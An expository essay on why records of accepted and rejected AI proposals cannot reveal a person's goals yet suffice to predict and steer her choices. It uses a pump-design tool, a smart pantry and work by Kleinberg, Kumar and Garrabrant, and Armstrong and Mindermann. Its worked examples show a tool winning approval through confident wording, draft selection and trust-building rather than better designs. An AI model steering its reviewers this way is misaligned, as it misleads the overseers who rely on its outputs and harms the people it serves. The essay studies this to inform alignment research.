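# Predicting and steering what people accept without knowing their goals

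## What is the difference between knowing a person's goals and predicting what they will accept?

Many AI systems make proposals that a person accepts or rejects. A programmer keeps or deletes suggested code, a mathematician accepts or rejects a proposed proof, and a shopper buys or ignores a recommended product. Each decision is evidence about the person who made it, and developers use this evidence to improve the next proposal. But people choose in haste, out of habit and under pressure, so the same choices can come from quite different wants, and observing more choices of the same kind does not settle which wants lie behind them. A system that cannot work out what people want should have trouble manipulating them if influencing their decisions requires knowing their goals, but it may not if knowing how they tend to decide is enough.

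### A pump, a summary and a reviewer

A design tool might propose pumps for an industrial plant. Each proposal consists of a full design and a one-page summary, and a reviewing engineer accepts or rejects it. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) describes a similar workflow, in which an AI system helps with planning, retrieval and coordinating software tools, while a human engineer provides judgement, validation and accountability.

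The tool is the *solver*, the system that proposes outputs. The engineer is the *chooser*, the person who accepts or rejects them. The *acceptance record* is the stored list of what the tool offered, in what circumstances, and what she decided each time. Her *goals* are what she wants from a pump: say, twenty years of service, low running costs and few call-outs at night. Where precision helps, one can write her goals as a utility function U that ranks outcomes, so that U(x) > U(y) whenever pump x would give her more of what she wants than pump y. The *acceptance function* is a different object. It gives the probability that she accepts output x in circumstances c:

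a(x, c) = P(accept | x, c)

Here x includes the wording of the summary as well as the pump, and c includes the hour, the engineer's workload and everything the tool has shown her before. U ranks pumps by how well they would serve her, while the acceptance function describes how she responds to a particular summary when she reads it.

We can use these terms to distinguish three tasks. Reconstructing her goals means inferring U from the record. Predicting acceptance means estimating a(x, c) for proposals she has not yet seen. Steering means choosing outputs to make her more likely to respond in a particular way, whether or not this serves her.

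Suppose the tool has made 400 proposals. Half the summaries open with energy efficiency and half with the margin against cavitation, the formation of vapour bubbles that wear away the moving parts. The tool picked the opening at random each time, so differences between the pumps should average out. She accepted 160 of the 200 proposals that led with efficiency and 100 of the 200 that led with cavitation. She may care more about energy bills than about wear. She may care most about wear and take a summary that leads with cavitation as a sign of trouble. Or she may read only the first two lines, and efficiency is the figure she can check fastest. The right pump for her depends on which explanation is true, but all three fit the acceptance rates of 80 and 50 per cent. The tool can forecast her next decision without any estimate of her goals. If the pattern holds, it can also raise its overall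 acceptance rate from 65 to 80 per cent by opening every summary with efficiency, even if the pumps are no better.

### The smart pantry

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, describe a household example of the same separation. A "smart" pantry monitors what its owner eats and orders food to match. They stipulate that the maker, which sells pantries as other firms sell fridges, gains nothing from overeating and wants only for the owner to enjoy the pantry for years and recommend it to friends. The pantry mostly does well. It never runs out of milk, and it occasionally includes a sample of an unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to love. But she cannot resist Doritos, and before the pantry arrived she limited herself to keeping a few small bags in the house. The pantry starts ordering large bags instead, then more of them, and she eats far more Doritos than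 she wants to.

The forecast that she will eat what is on the shelf is correct every week. But the pantry also stocks the shelf, and this undoes her old rule about small bags, which was a way of controlling her own circumstances. The pantry undoes the rule without containing any representation of it, and even though its manufacturer means well.

A year earlier, three of the same researchers, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), had worked out a mechanism for this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They begin with a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. They model the user of an online platform as two decision-makers. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to each item and, with probability p, moves the user on to the next. Otherwise a reflective "system 2" decides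 whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens with probability 1 − q after each one. For every item, it also gives up W, the value of spending that time elsewhere. The platform's goal in the model is to make users happy, but it only has data on engagement, such as how long they stay.

If system 1 played no part, longer sessions would mean happier users. With system 1 in play the user overruns. Once system 2 has had enough, she consumes on average another p/(1 − p) items before it regains control. From these rules it follows that

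expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p)

With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, for example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lengthens the average session from 6 items to 9 but lowers the user's net benefit from 4 to 1. If p instead stays at 0.5 and better content raises q to 0.875, the average session also grows to 9 items, but the net benefit rises to 7. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell these two users apart. In the first case, if p rises further to 0.9, the net benefit drops to −4 and system 2, which looks ahead, stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an account of heavy users who suddenly go "cold turkey". Their stylised model shows that a platform with good intentions could do harm in this way, but it does not show how often real platforms do.

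*The Inversion Problem*, by Kleinberg and colleagues, extends the argument to any task that aims to infer a mental state missing from the behavioural data, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement. They call these tasks inversion problems and compare them with sonar, where the raw data are the times echoes take to return, and only a physical model of sound in water can turn those times into distances. Inferring a mental state from behaviour likewise requires a psychological model. Without one, more data will improve forecasts of behaviour but reveal no more about the mental state.

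One of their examples resembles the case of the pump reviewer. Developers who automate the reading of X-rays usually train a system on what radiologists said about past images, although they want the conclusions radiologists would reach at their best. These can differ because radiologists get tired. Studies suggest that errors may be as much as 25 per cent more common at the end of a shift than at the start, and Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such system that takes hours worked into account. An acceptance record for pumps presumably also includes approvals the reviewer gave when tired.

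Their best evidence from the field is an audit of Facebook. The News Feed, which ranks friends' posts by predicted engagement, placed posts by friends of another race lower for users in the United States, and posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India. Yet the users surveyed in the audit valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. Friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. This contrast and a laboratory experiment with time pressure both support the explanation that quick, automatic choices carried a bias into the data, though neither observes the mental process itself.

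They therefore conclude that algorithms should infer mental states and stop treating predicted behaviour as a substitute. They suggest comparing quick signals such as clicks with slower ones such as reading an article to the end, and asking a small sample of users what they want, then extrapolating to similar users. They acknowledge that formal techniques for doing this mostly do not exist, and they do not expect anyone to measure "true" preferences. They think partial inversion would still help. For example, a pantry that treated Doritos as a doubtful case would already help its owner.

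All of this advice is for builders who want to serve people. More important here, Kleinberg and colleagues concede that builders who simply wanted to increase eating or maximise engagement would face no inversion problem, and prediction would be enough for them.

### The case for AI without human models

A separate line of thought in AI safety treats knowledge about people as a hazard. Kumar, of DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), where they call for more work on advanced systems that function without "human models". By this they mean models of the procedures people use to evaluate outcomes, such as approval or what looks good in limited time, rather than models of what people want on reflection. Their example is an accurate machine-learning model of people's yes-or-no approval of described outcomes.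 In the terms of the pump example, such a model is an estimate of the acceptance function.

Their leading argument concerns audits. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and the design looks good to the people who check it. If the system had no model of human approval, that is fair evidence that the design is good. If it did have one, the design may look good because it fits the checkers' judgement, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. As the pupil's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of what the pupil knows.

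They also worry about bugs. If developers make a mistake in building a very capable system, they would rather that the faulty system had little information about people to misuse. Hacking, concealment and outright manipulation are, they write, "much easier with access to a good psychological model of humans", because such a model makes it possible to anticipate people's mistakes and their reactions. (Two further concerns, that a detailed model of a person might itself be sentient or might contain agent-like parts, have less to do with steering.)

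Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human models make manipulation easier, not that a system without them would be unable to manipulate anyone. They say their arguments are not decisive. They admit that it is hard to specify useful tasks without reference to people, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them. They also grant that part of the audit problem remains without human models. When people reject a flawed design, debug the system and run it again, the whole process tends towards outputs that get past the checkers, even if nothing in it models them. They call this "outer-loop" pressure and think it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its judges. In the pump example, the engineer's verdict feeds back after every proposal, so the pressure should be stronger than in an occasional audit.

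Other proposals also try to make AI safer by keeping it from modelling people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes "STEM AI", which developers would train purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, while using transparency tools to check that it considers nothing else. Without complex models of human behaviour, it should be much less able to trick people. But Hubinger warns that it might still create another system that isn't confined in the same way, and that nobody could use it for research on aligning AI with people, because its safety comes from not modelling them. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list allows, partly so that it cannot manipulate its programmers. A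 commenter on that page doubts that developers would accept so large a loss of usefulness, and adds that a system that becomes dangerous once it starts thinking about people probably already has something deeply wrong with it.

*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* describes a narrower variant. The "instrumental policy" is to predict what a human would say instead of answering a question honestly, and the proposal is to withhold enough information about people and the training process that honest answers become easier to learn. The post also raises the objection that this resembles "security through obscurity", because safety depends on a fixed set of facts staying hidden from an increasingly sophisticated learner. The same objection applies to the whole family of approaches.

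*AI and World Models* (2026) proposes an "Engineer AI" that can only design devices and supply a tractable theory of each one. Even this purely technical system needs a shared vocabulary with its user so that the two can discuss what a device is supposed to do.

### The inference in question

What these proposals withhold is knowledge of how people think and behave. A more comfortable argument reaches a similar conclusion at less expense, since on this argument nobody has to withhold anything:

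1. Acceptance records do not identify the chooser's goals.
2. Steering or manipulating people requires identifying their goals.
3. Therefore a solver that learns about people from acceptance records can do little steering.

None of the writers above makes this argument. Kumar and Garrabrant in particular count a predictor of approval among the things to be wary of.

A mathematical proof supports the claim about acceptance records. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that any goals are compatible with a person's behaviour if one makes no assumptions about how well the person plans. They assume an observer who can already predict the person's actions perfectly, and even this observer cannot determine the person's goals without such assumptions.

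Premise 2 is the disputed one. It treats knowing a person's goals as necessary, but a dependable pattern in how they decide seems to be an adequate substitute. The pump tool had such a pattern in the effect of an opening line, and the pantry had one in what happened to every bag of Doritos. The premise is still somewhat plausible, because a good salesperson usually starts by asking what the customer wants. For manipulation in particular, much depends on the definition, since writers disagree about whether it requires intent.

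The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that the solver has no information besides the acceptance record. Many systems learn from a great deal of human writing before they encounter any particular chooser, and Kumar and Garrabrant expect models of humans to be much more likely in a system that learns from human text and video than in one that learns in an artificial virtual world.

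A defender of premise 2 could argue for a weaker version, in which a pattern in past decisions may be enough to nudge a familiar decision, but steering someone through situations unlike any in the record requires understanding their goals. The pump tool has a record of 400 decisions about two kinds of opening line, but none about what the engineer would do if the plant switched from water to acid. For predicting that, a correct account of her goals would be more useful than the whole record.

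## Why do records of choices fail to settle what a person wants?

The pump engineer's acceptance rates of 80 and 50 per cent fitted three different accounts of what she wants. Goals are *non-identifiable* when different accounts of them fit the same data equally well. The engineer's record has this problem for four reasons. The same choices can be best for different goals. The record covers only the pumps that the tool offered. Her choices depend on what she believes about pumps, not only on what she wants from them. And she makes mistakes, which look the same in the record as choices she would stand by. Well-chosen data can greatly reduce the first three problems. Mistakes are harder, because no amount of data can show which choices were mistakes without an assumption about how she decides.

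### Different goals that lead to the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer goals from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. The inverse problem starts from the behaviour and searches for the reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal, and treated the size of this set as a key difficulty. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes all behaviours equally good.

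Ruling out the zero reward doesn't help much. Suppose approving a pump takes the engineer 6 units of effort in paperwork. Every pump she approves starts running a year later, and she counts a reward one year away at 0.9 of its value. If she wants working pumps, and a new pump starting is worth 10 to her, then an approval is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 today. If she only likes signing off projects, she might get 9 from the signature and nothing when the pump starts. Either way she gains 9 for 6 units of effort, so she approves.

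A general recipe produces such pairs. Take any reward function R, choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s is the present situation, a the action, s′ the situation that follows, E the average over what might follow, and γ the discount factor (0.9 for the engineer). In the example, Φ is 10 while an approved pump awaits installation and 0 otherwise. Approval then gains 9, and the start of the pump loses 10, which brings it down to nothing. Over a whole course of events the added terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting situation, which the engineer cannot change. So the additions never affect which action is best. Researchers call this *potential shaping*.

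How much ambiguity remains depends on the kind of data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked this out for several kinds in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming unlimited data. When a person always acts optimally, her choices show which action is best but very little about how much better it is. When she makes random mistakes, and makes fewer of them when more is at stake, how often she errs also shows how strongly she prefers one option to another. Noisy choices can therefore be more informative than perfect ones, although potential shaping still leaves them ambiguous. Noisy comparisons between every possible pair of stretches of behaviour would leave no ambiguity about how much she values events that can happen. But this depends on the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues point out that real people rarely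 fit the assumed form.

They also explain why the ambiguity is often harmless. If every reward function that fits the data recommends the same action, a helper does not need to know which one is true. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), describes a Google Maps project that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent. The project did not require proof that the learned function was the only one that fitted the data.

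Both reward functions fit the engineer's behaviour at her current plant perfectly, but they predict different choices if circumstances change. Suppose she moves to a company that cancels half of its approved pumps before installation. If she wants working pumps, an approval is now worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 to her, which is less than the burden of the paperwork, so she stops approving pumps. If she likes signing things off, she keeps approving them.

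Economists who study choices over time have the same problem, and Rawat and Rust describe their usual solution, an "anchor action" whose reward the researcher assumes to be known in every situation. For the engineer, the researcher might set the reward for rejecting a pump at 0. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a constraint of this kind to pick one reward function from all those that would produce the same behaviour. The constraint is partly a convention, and it can be wrong. Rejecting a pump may be no trouble for the engineer on a quiet morning, but on a Friday afternoon it may mean another meeting with the supplier. If the researcher ignores this difference, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits her behaviour exactly.

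A better solution is to observe her at both plants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, is enough to recover the reward function up to a constant. Their proof applies to people who choose with a known kind of randomness.

### What the tool never offered

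*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, behaviour determines a reward function only up to potential shaping and any change in situations that never arise. The engineer's record contains no pumps for acid, so it would be the same whether she thought a good acid pump worth almost any price or refused to have one on site.

The problem can also arise in situations less unfamiliar than acid. Skalse and colleagues consider rewards that depend on where an action leads, and a new environment where the same action leads to somewhat different results. A reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any average reward to each action whose results have changed. This is a worst case, and it depends on letting rewards vary with the result, but it means that a close fit to past choices guarantees nothing about the new environment.

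The set of options also shapes what a choice means. An acceptance shows at most that the engineer preferred accepting a pump to rejecting it. She accepted 160 efficiency-led pumps, but she might have preferred a design that the tool never produced to all of them. Rules she has no say in can also look like tastes. If the purchasing department forbids pumps above a certain price, and the tool has no information about the rule, an algorithm will infer that she dislikes expensive pumps. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that choices reveal what people value only relative to the options and information they had, and that a model which leaves out a constraint may treat it as part of the reward.

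In principle this gap is the easiest to close, because the tool can offer a wider range of pumps. But the record narrows if the tool offers less variety. Once it stops opening summaries with cavitation because those summaries do badly, it gets no more evidence about how she responds to them.

### Wants and beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the role of beliefs with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, which Bob can beat only with an unlikely pair of tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and believe, based on his manner, that his hand is stronger. The two goals are opposites here, but each leads to the same call when combined with a suitable belief.

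The engineer's beliefs can offset her wants in a less dramatic way. Say she rejects any pump whose expected loss from cavitation exceeds 1 unit. A 2 per cent chance of a failure she rates at 50 units gives an expected loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1, and so does a 5 per cent chance of a failure she rates at 20. An engineer who thinks failures are rare but dreads them will make the same decision about this pump as one who thinks they are common but minor. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) examines this kind of trade-off in a statistical model. Choices under uncertainty depend on beliefs and utilities only through their product, so a change in one can almost cancel a change in the other. The paper claims that such choices provide little information for separating the two at realistic sample sizes, but not that separation is impossible.

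*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves that, for a person who uses information rationally, the right choices between pairs of options can identify both the utilities and the distribution of beliefs. The proof starts with choices between certain outcomes, which reveal the utilities because beliefs play no part in them. It then uses choices between an uncertain option and a mixture of the best and worst outcomes at known odds. The odds at which the person switches reveal what she believes. A researcher could first ask the engineer to choose between one guaranteed call-out at night and a guaranteed addition to the energy bill, and then ask about risky pumps. The tool's record contains no such questions, because every pump in it has its own uncertain risks.

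When researchers already know what someone wants, they can also use her choices to infer what she believes. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably serve to win the game. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing, placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, and could then infer what the players believed about where to serve. Even a known reward doesn't always suffice. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyses experiments in which people guess which of two cages a sample came from. Someone who always picks the cage she thinks likelier reveals only whether she puts the probability of a given cage above or below one half, so many different beliefs fit her answers. If she sometimes errs at random, researchers can recover her beliefs from the pattern of her errors.

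These successes depend on having the right theory of choice. If everyone in a population maximises expected utility, data on how often people choose each option can uniquely identify the population's mix of preferences. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) finds that this uniqueness also holds for one important class of alternative theories, but fails for weighted expected utility, which is closely related to expected utility. A proof that people's preferences are identifiable can therefore stop applying if its assumptions about how they choose are slightly wrong.

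### Wants and mistakes

All the positive results so far rest on an assumption about how people turn wants into choices. A typical algorithm for inferring rewards assumes that a person picks the best option except for random slips. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the odds of acceptance measures how much more she values accepting than rejecting. The engineer's odds of accepting are 80 to 20 for summaries that open with efficiency, and ln(80/20) is about 1.39. For summaries that open with cavitation, the odds are 50 to 50, and the logarithm is 0. The pumps described in the two groups are alike on average, so the algorithm would infer that she values an opening line about efficiency at 1.39 units, whichever pump it describes. Most people would say she is making a mistake in how she reads the summaries, but the data are also consistent with her valuing the opening line itself.

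Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn without any assumption of this kind. They describe a person in three parts. Her *policy*, π, is a complete list of what she does in every situation. Her *reward function*, R, expresses what she wants. Her *planner*, p, turns what she wants into behaviour, and includes all her skill, habits and biases. It is a function that takes any reward function and returns a policy. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is a hypothesis about her, compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

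Their theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So a person's behaviour cannot rule out any goal. It hardly restricts the planner either, since it rules out only planners that cannot produce π for any reward function.

A simplified version of the engineer's policy shows what this means. Suppose she accepts every pump whose summary opens with efficiency and rejects every pump whose summary opens with cavitation. Let R be 1 when she does what this policy prescribes and 0 when she does anything else. Three pairs then fit her equally well:

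| What she wants | How she turns wants into choices | Opening on efficiency | Opening on cavitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | Accepts (1 against 0) | Rejects (1 against 0) |
| −R | Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | Accepts (−1 against 0) | Rejects (−1 against 0) |
| Nothing (0 for every action) | Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | Accepts | Rejects |

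The rational engineer gets exactly what she wants, the anti-rational engineer gets the worst available result every time, and nothing that happens to the indifferent engineer is good or bad for her. A helper would have to treat them quite differently, but a system that only has to forecast their next decisions can ignore these differences because all three make identical choices.

Watching the engineer at more plants doesn't help. Each new plant adds situations to her policy, and all three pairs can be extended to fit them. The rational pair gets another 1 in its reward function, the anti-rational pair another −1, and the indifferent planner another line in its list. Watching her at a company that cancels half its pumps could show an observer whether she loves working pumps or signatures, but only if the observer already assumed that she pursues her goals sensibly.

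Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier result about corrupted reward signals. Regret measures how much worse a course of action turns out than the best one available. Whatever a helper does, its regret is at least half of the largest possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without an extra premise.

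### Why simplicity does not decide

Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that Occam's razor does not rule out the anti-rational engineer, however far-fetched that hypothesis seems. Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits, and scientists routinely use it to dismiss far-fetched ones.

They measure the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Given the simplest planner-reward pair that fits the engineer, one short extra instruction runs its planner on its reward function to produce her policy, so the policy can't be much more complex than the pair. A few more short instructions turn the policy into the indifferent pair, by wrapping it in a planner that ignores the reward and adding a reward of zero. A few others turn it into the rational pair, by giving a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to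 everything else. If the simplest pair took a million bits and the extra instructions took a hundred, neither constructed pair would need more than 1,000,100 bits. Both pairs are always close in complexity to the simplest pair, however complicated her behaviour is.

A similar argument covers opposite goals. One can turn any pair (p, R) into the pair (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that reverses the sign of a reward function before passing it to p. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair produces the same behaviour. Its description is longer by only about two minus signs, so simplicity gives almost no basis for distinguishing what the engineer wants from the exact opposite.

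These arguments assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the steps briefly. Occam's razor still fails if we count the running time of programs as well as their length. The arguments show that the bad explanations are simple, but not that the sensible explanation is more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that it is, and give examples in support. A sensible account of a person has to specify the size of each of her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such details, whereas the three pairs in the table contain no information about bias. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than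 behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

This last step is open to a good objection. An explanation can contain more information than the behaviour it explains without needing a longer program than the behaviour does. The engineer's brain produced her choices, and the shortest program for producing them might well work through her real goals and biases. The argument also seems to prove too much. A "law" that simply lists every event in the universe could be built from the true laws with a few extra instructions, yet few people conclude that physicists can't discover laws by preferring simple ones.

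The objection weakens the conjecture but not the argument about opposite goals. A pair and its reversal differ in length by a few instructions at most, and which of them is shorter may depend on the programming language. Further observation can't widen the gap because both make the same predictions. Physicists can accept rival theories that agree about every event, but a helper can't, because it needs to know which outcomes are good for the person. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* says that the purpose of attributing preferences to people, in the sense that matters here, is to find out what would satisfy them, not to predict them better.

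### Assumptions from outside the record

People judge each other's goals and mistakes every day, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*. The assumptions are about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

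For the engineer, a natural normative assumption is that the order of sentences in a summary is no reason to prefer one pump to another. This rules out that she wants summaries to open with efficiency for its own sake. Because the tool picked the openings at random, the assumption also implies that some of her decisions are mistakes, but not which ones. She may be approving too many pumps when efficiency comes first, or rejecting too many when cavitation does. If the tool could also measure how long she reads, we could narrow this down by further assuming that she decides better when she reads the whole page.

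*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses methods that learn how people err by studying them on tasks where the researcher already knows the goal. One earlier project estimated drivers' skill from the knowledge that hitting obstacles is undesirable. A plant manager could do something similar by slipping pumps with known faults into the engineer's queue and counting how many she approves under each opening line. The results would show how far the wording misleads her if she wants to catch the faults and makes the same kinds of error in her ordinary work. Both conditions are plausible, but the first is an assumption about her goals that her choices alone could not have established.

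*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) takes a related approach for people who evaluate an AI system without seeing everything it does. It starts from a model of what the evaluators believe about the system's behaviour. The model is *complete* if any change to the evaluators' goals that would leave their feedback the same would also leave the true value of everything the system could do the same. The feedback then determines those values. This definition specifies how much an assumption about people must supply to remove the ambiguity, but someone still has to provide a correct model of what the evaluators believe. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) has a less demanding goal. It looks for a reward function that reproduces a player's strategic responses, rather than the player's exact reward, but it still relies on some of the players being approximately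 optimal.

Normative assumptions are also open to dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a study of a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of survey questions can also change how people describe their own values. Asking the engineer which of her decisions were mistakes would still provide useful evidence, but her answer might depend on how and when someone asked.

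A system may not need a complete theory of human error to make progress. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI system which already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. Comments below the post express caution about whether this would pick out the right assumptions, but also the view that it would get much closer than other approaches. A solver trained on human writing has already learned many of the judgements people share about what others want and where they go wrong, and it could use them to make a reasonable guess about the engineer.

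## Why can acceptance be predicted when goals cannot be identified?

A system built to help the engineer needs a good guess about her goals, because it has to find pumps that are good for her, but a system built only to win her approval does not. An explanation of a person fits her behaviour only if it reproduces that behaviour, so any two explanations that fit everything she would do must make the same prediction about which proposal she is most likely to accept. This is why the rational, anti-rational and indifferent engineers all accepted the same pumps. Premise 2 of the comfortable argument, that steering people requires identifying their goals, is therefore wrong, although a system with too little data may still fail to steer them.

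### What every fitting explanation has in common

Write h for the history up to some moment: every summary the tool has shown the engineer, what she decided each time, and anything else she has seen. Write x for the next summary. Her policy π then gives the probability

π(accept | h, x)

for every history and every summary that could follow it. This is the acceptance function again, with the history as the circumstances. If a planner-reward pair (p, R) fits her policy, the probability of acceptance that it implies is

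p(R)(accept | h, x) = π(accept | h, x)

Neither p nor R appears on the right-hand side. Every pair that fits gives the same number for each summary, and so ranks the same summary first. This holds even if the solver is unsure which pair is right. If it gives one pair a weight of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, and each implies a 0.73 chance that she accepts, the weighted average is also 0.73.

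The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann is therefore no reason to expect bad predictions, since it assumes perfect ones. (In their notation a policy depends only on the present state and never varies at random, but they point out that a state can encode the whole history and that the setting can also represent pseudo-random behaviour.)

Because the policy covers histories, the argument extends to influence that builds up over time. Suppose the tool has one pump to propose today and another tomorrow. A confident summary has a 0.73 chance of success today, but the engineer tires of the style, and a second one tomorrow has a 0.60 chance. A plain summary has a 0.50 chance today, but it earns her trust, and a confident one tomorrow then has a 0.90 chance. For simplicity, assume that her answer today doesn't affect tomorrow's chances. Two confident summaries get 0.73 + 0.60 = 1.33 acceptances on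 average, while a plain one followed by a confident one gets 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40. A tool that plans ahead would give up some approval today to get more tomorrow. It needs only the four probabilities to do this, all of which come from π, though an onlooker might say that it was cultivating her trust.

The same reasoning applies to longer plans. Given the solver's plan, the chance of any sequence of answers is the product of the chances of each answer given what came before. All the fitting pairs therefore rank the solver's plans in the same order, provided its aim depends only on what it offers and how she responds. If it aims instead to make her better off, a plan's value depends on R, and the pairs can give completely different rankings.

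Armstrong and Mindermann apply their framework to manipulation in an appendix. They imagine a person who follows her ordinary policy unless a switch in her situation is on. When it is on, an outside system has replaced that policy with one that serves some other reward, perhaps through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. They consider three combinations of wants and rationality that fit her behaviour in both positions. She may be rational throughout and want something different when the switch is on. She may want the same things as before, in which case the system has overridden her. Or she may have lost her rationality but still, by coincidence, do what best serves her new wants. Her behaviour rules out the possibility that she is rational and her wants never change, because she would then act the same way in both positions. It doesn't show which of the other three is right, but a system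 could predict what she would do after the switch without knowing which.

They define an action as overriding her reward function if it puts her in a situation where her policy leads to high regret by that function. Whether a system has overridden her therefore depends on which reward function is hers, but its effect on her behaviour is the same whichever one it is. The definition has no neutral baseline, so failing to help a person become perfectly rational also counts as overriding her, an odd consequence that they acknowledge.

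Evidence about how a person reasons might distinguish between explanations that fit her behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice, the poker player who may want either Bob's money or Bob himself. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. Both call in the hand described earlier, but someone who could read Alice's program would see what she wanted, assuming that the names in it mean what they appear to mean. Knowing this would be very useful to a friend of Alice's, but it would not improve the forecasts of a gambler who could already predict her decision in every hand.

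No practical system stores a separate probability for every history, so the most efficient way to predict someone may be to assume that she has certain goals and work out how she would pursue them. This is often a good method, but the assumed goals need not be her real ones. They only have to produce the right predictions when combined with the assumed planner, and the theorem guarantees that many false combinations of goals and planner will do so.

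### Confident wording and a good test result

We can put numbers on this with a logit model, a standard way of turning a score into a probability. Suppose the engineer's response to a summary depends on whether its wording is confident and whether it reports a good test result:

score = −1 + 2 × (confident wording) + 1 × (good test result)

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Each bracket is 1 if the summary has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A confident summary without a good result has a score of 1, so she accepts it with probability 0.73. A plain summary with a good result has a score of 0, which gives a probability of 0.50.

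Two hypotheses could explain why she responds to confidence. In the first, she cares only about reliable pumps and reads confident wording as evidence of reliability. That habit would have been sensible when colleagues wrote the summaries and sounded confident only when they had reason to be. But the tool can write any summary confidently, so its wording carries no information about the pump. In the second, she enjoys confident prose, and that pleasure is part of what she wants. The table shows how much better off she is, on average, accepting a pump than rejecting it, in the same units as the score.

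| Summary | Score | P(accept) | Her gain if confidence misleads her | Her gain if she enjoys confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no good result | −1 | 0.27 | −1 | −1 |
| Plain, good result | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident, no good result | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | 1 |
| Confident, good result | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the tool has time either to polish the wording or to run a simulation that would produce a good result. Polishing gives it a 0.73 chance of approval, and running the simulation gives it a 0.50 chance. A tool that counts acceptances will therefore polish, whether she enjoys confident prose or is misled by it, because its calculation is the same in both cases. If she enjoys confident prose, accepting leaves her 1 unit better off, but if it misleads her, accepting leaves her 1 unit worse off than turning the pump down.

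Most people would guess that confidence misleads her, but a tool without the background knowledge behind that guess would win her approval just as well.

### Choosing from many drafts

So far the tool has chosen between two summaries. A system that writes text can easily produce a hundred drafts and submit the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose the scores of its drafts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that she accepts an average draft half the time. The best of several drafts will usually score well above 0, and we can ask how likely she is to accept a draft with the average top score.

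| Drafts to choose from | Average top score | P(accept) at that score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.92 |
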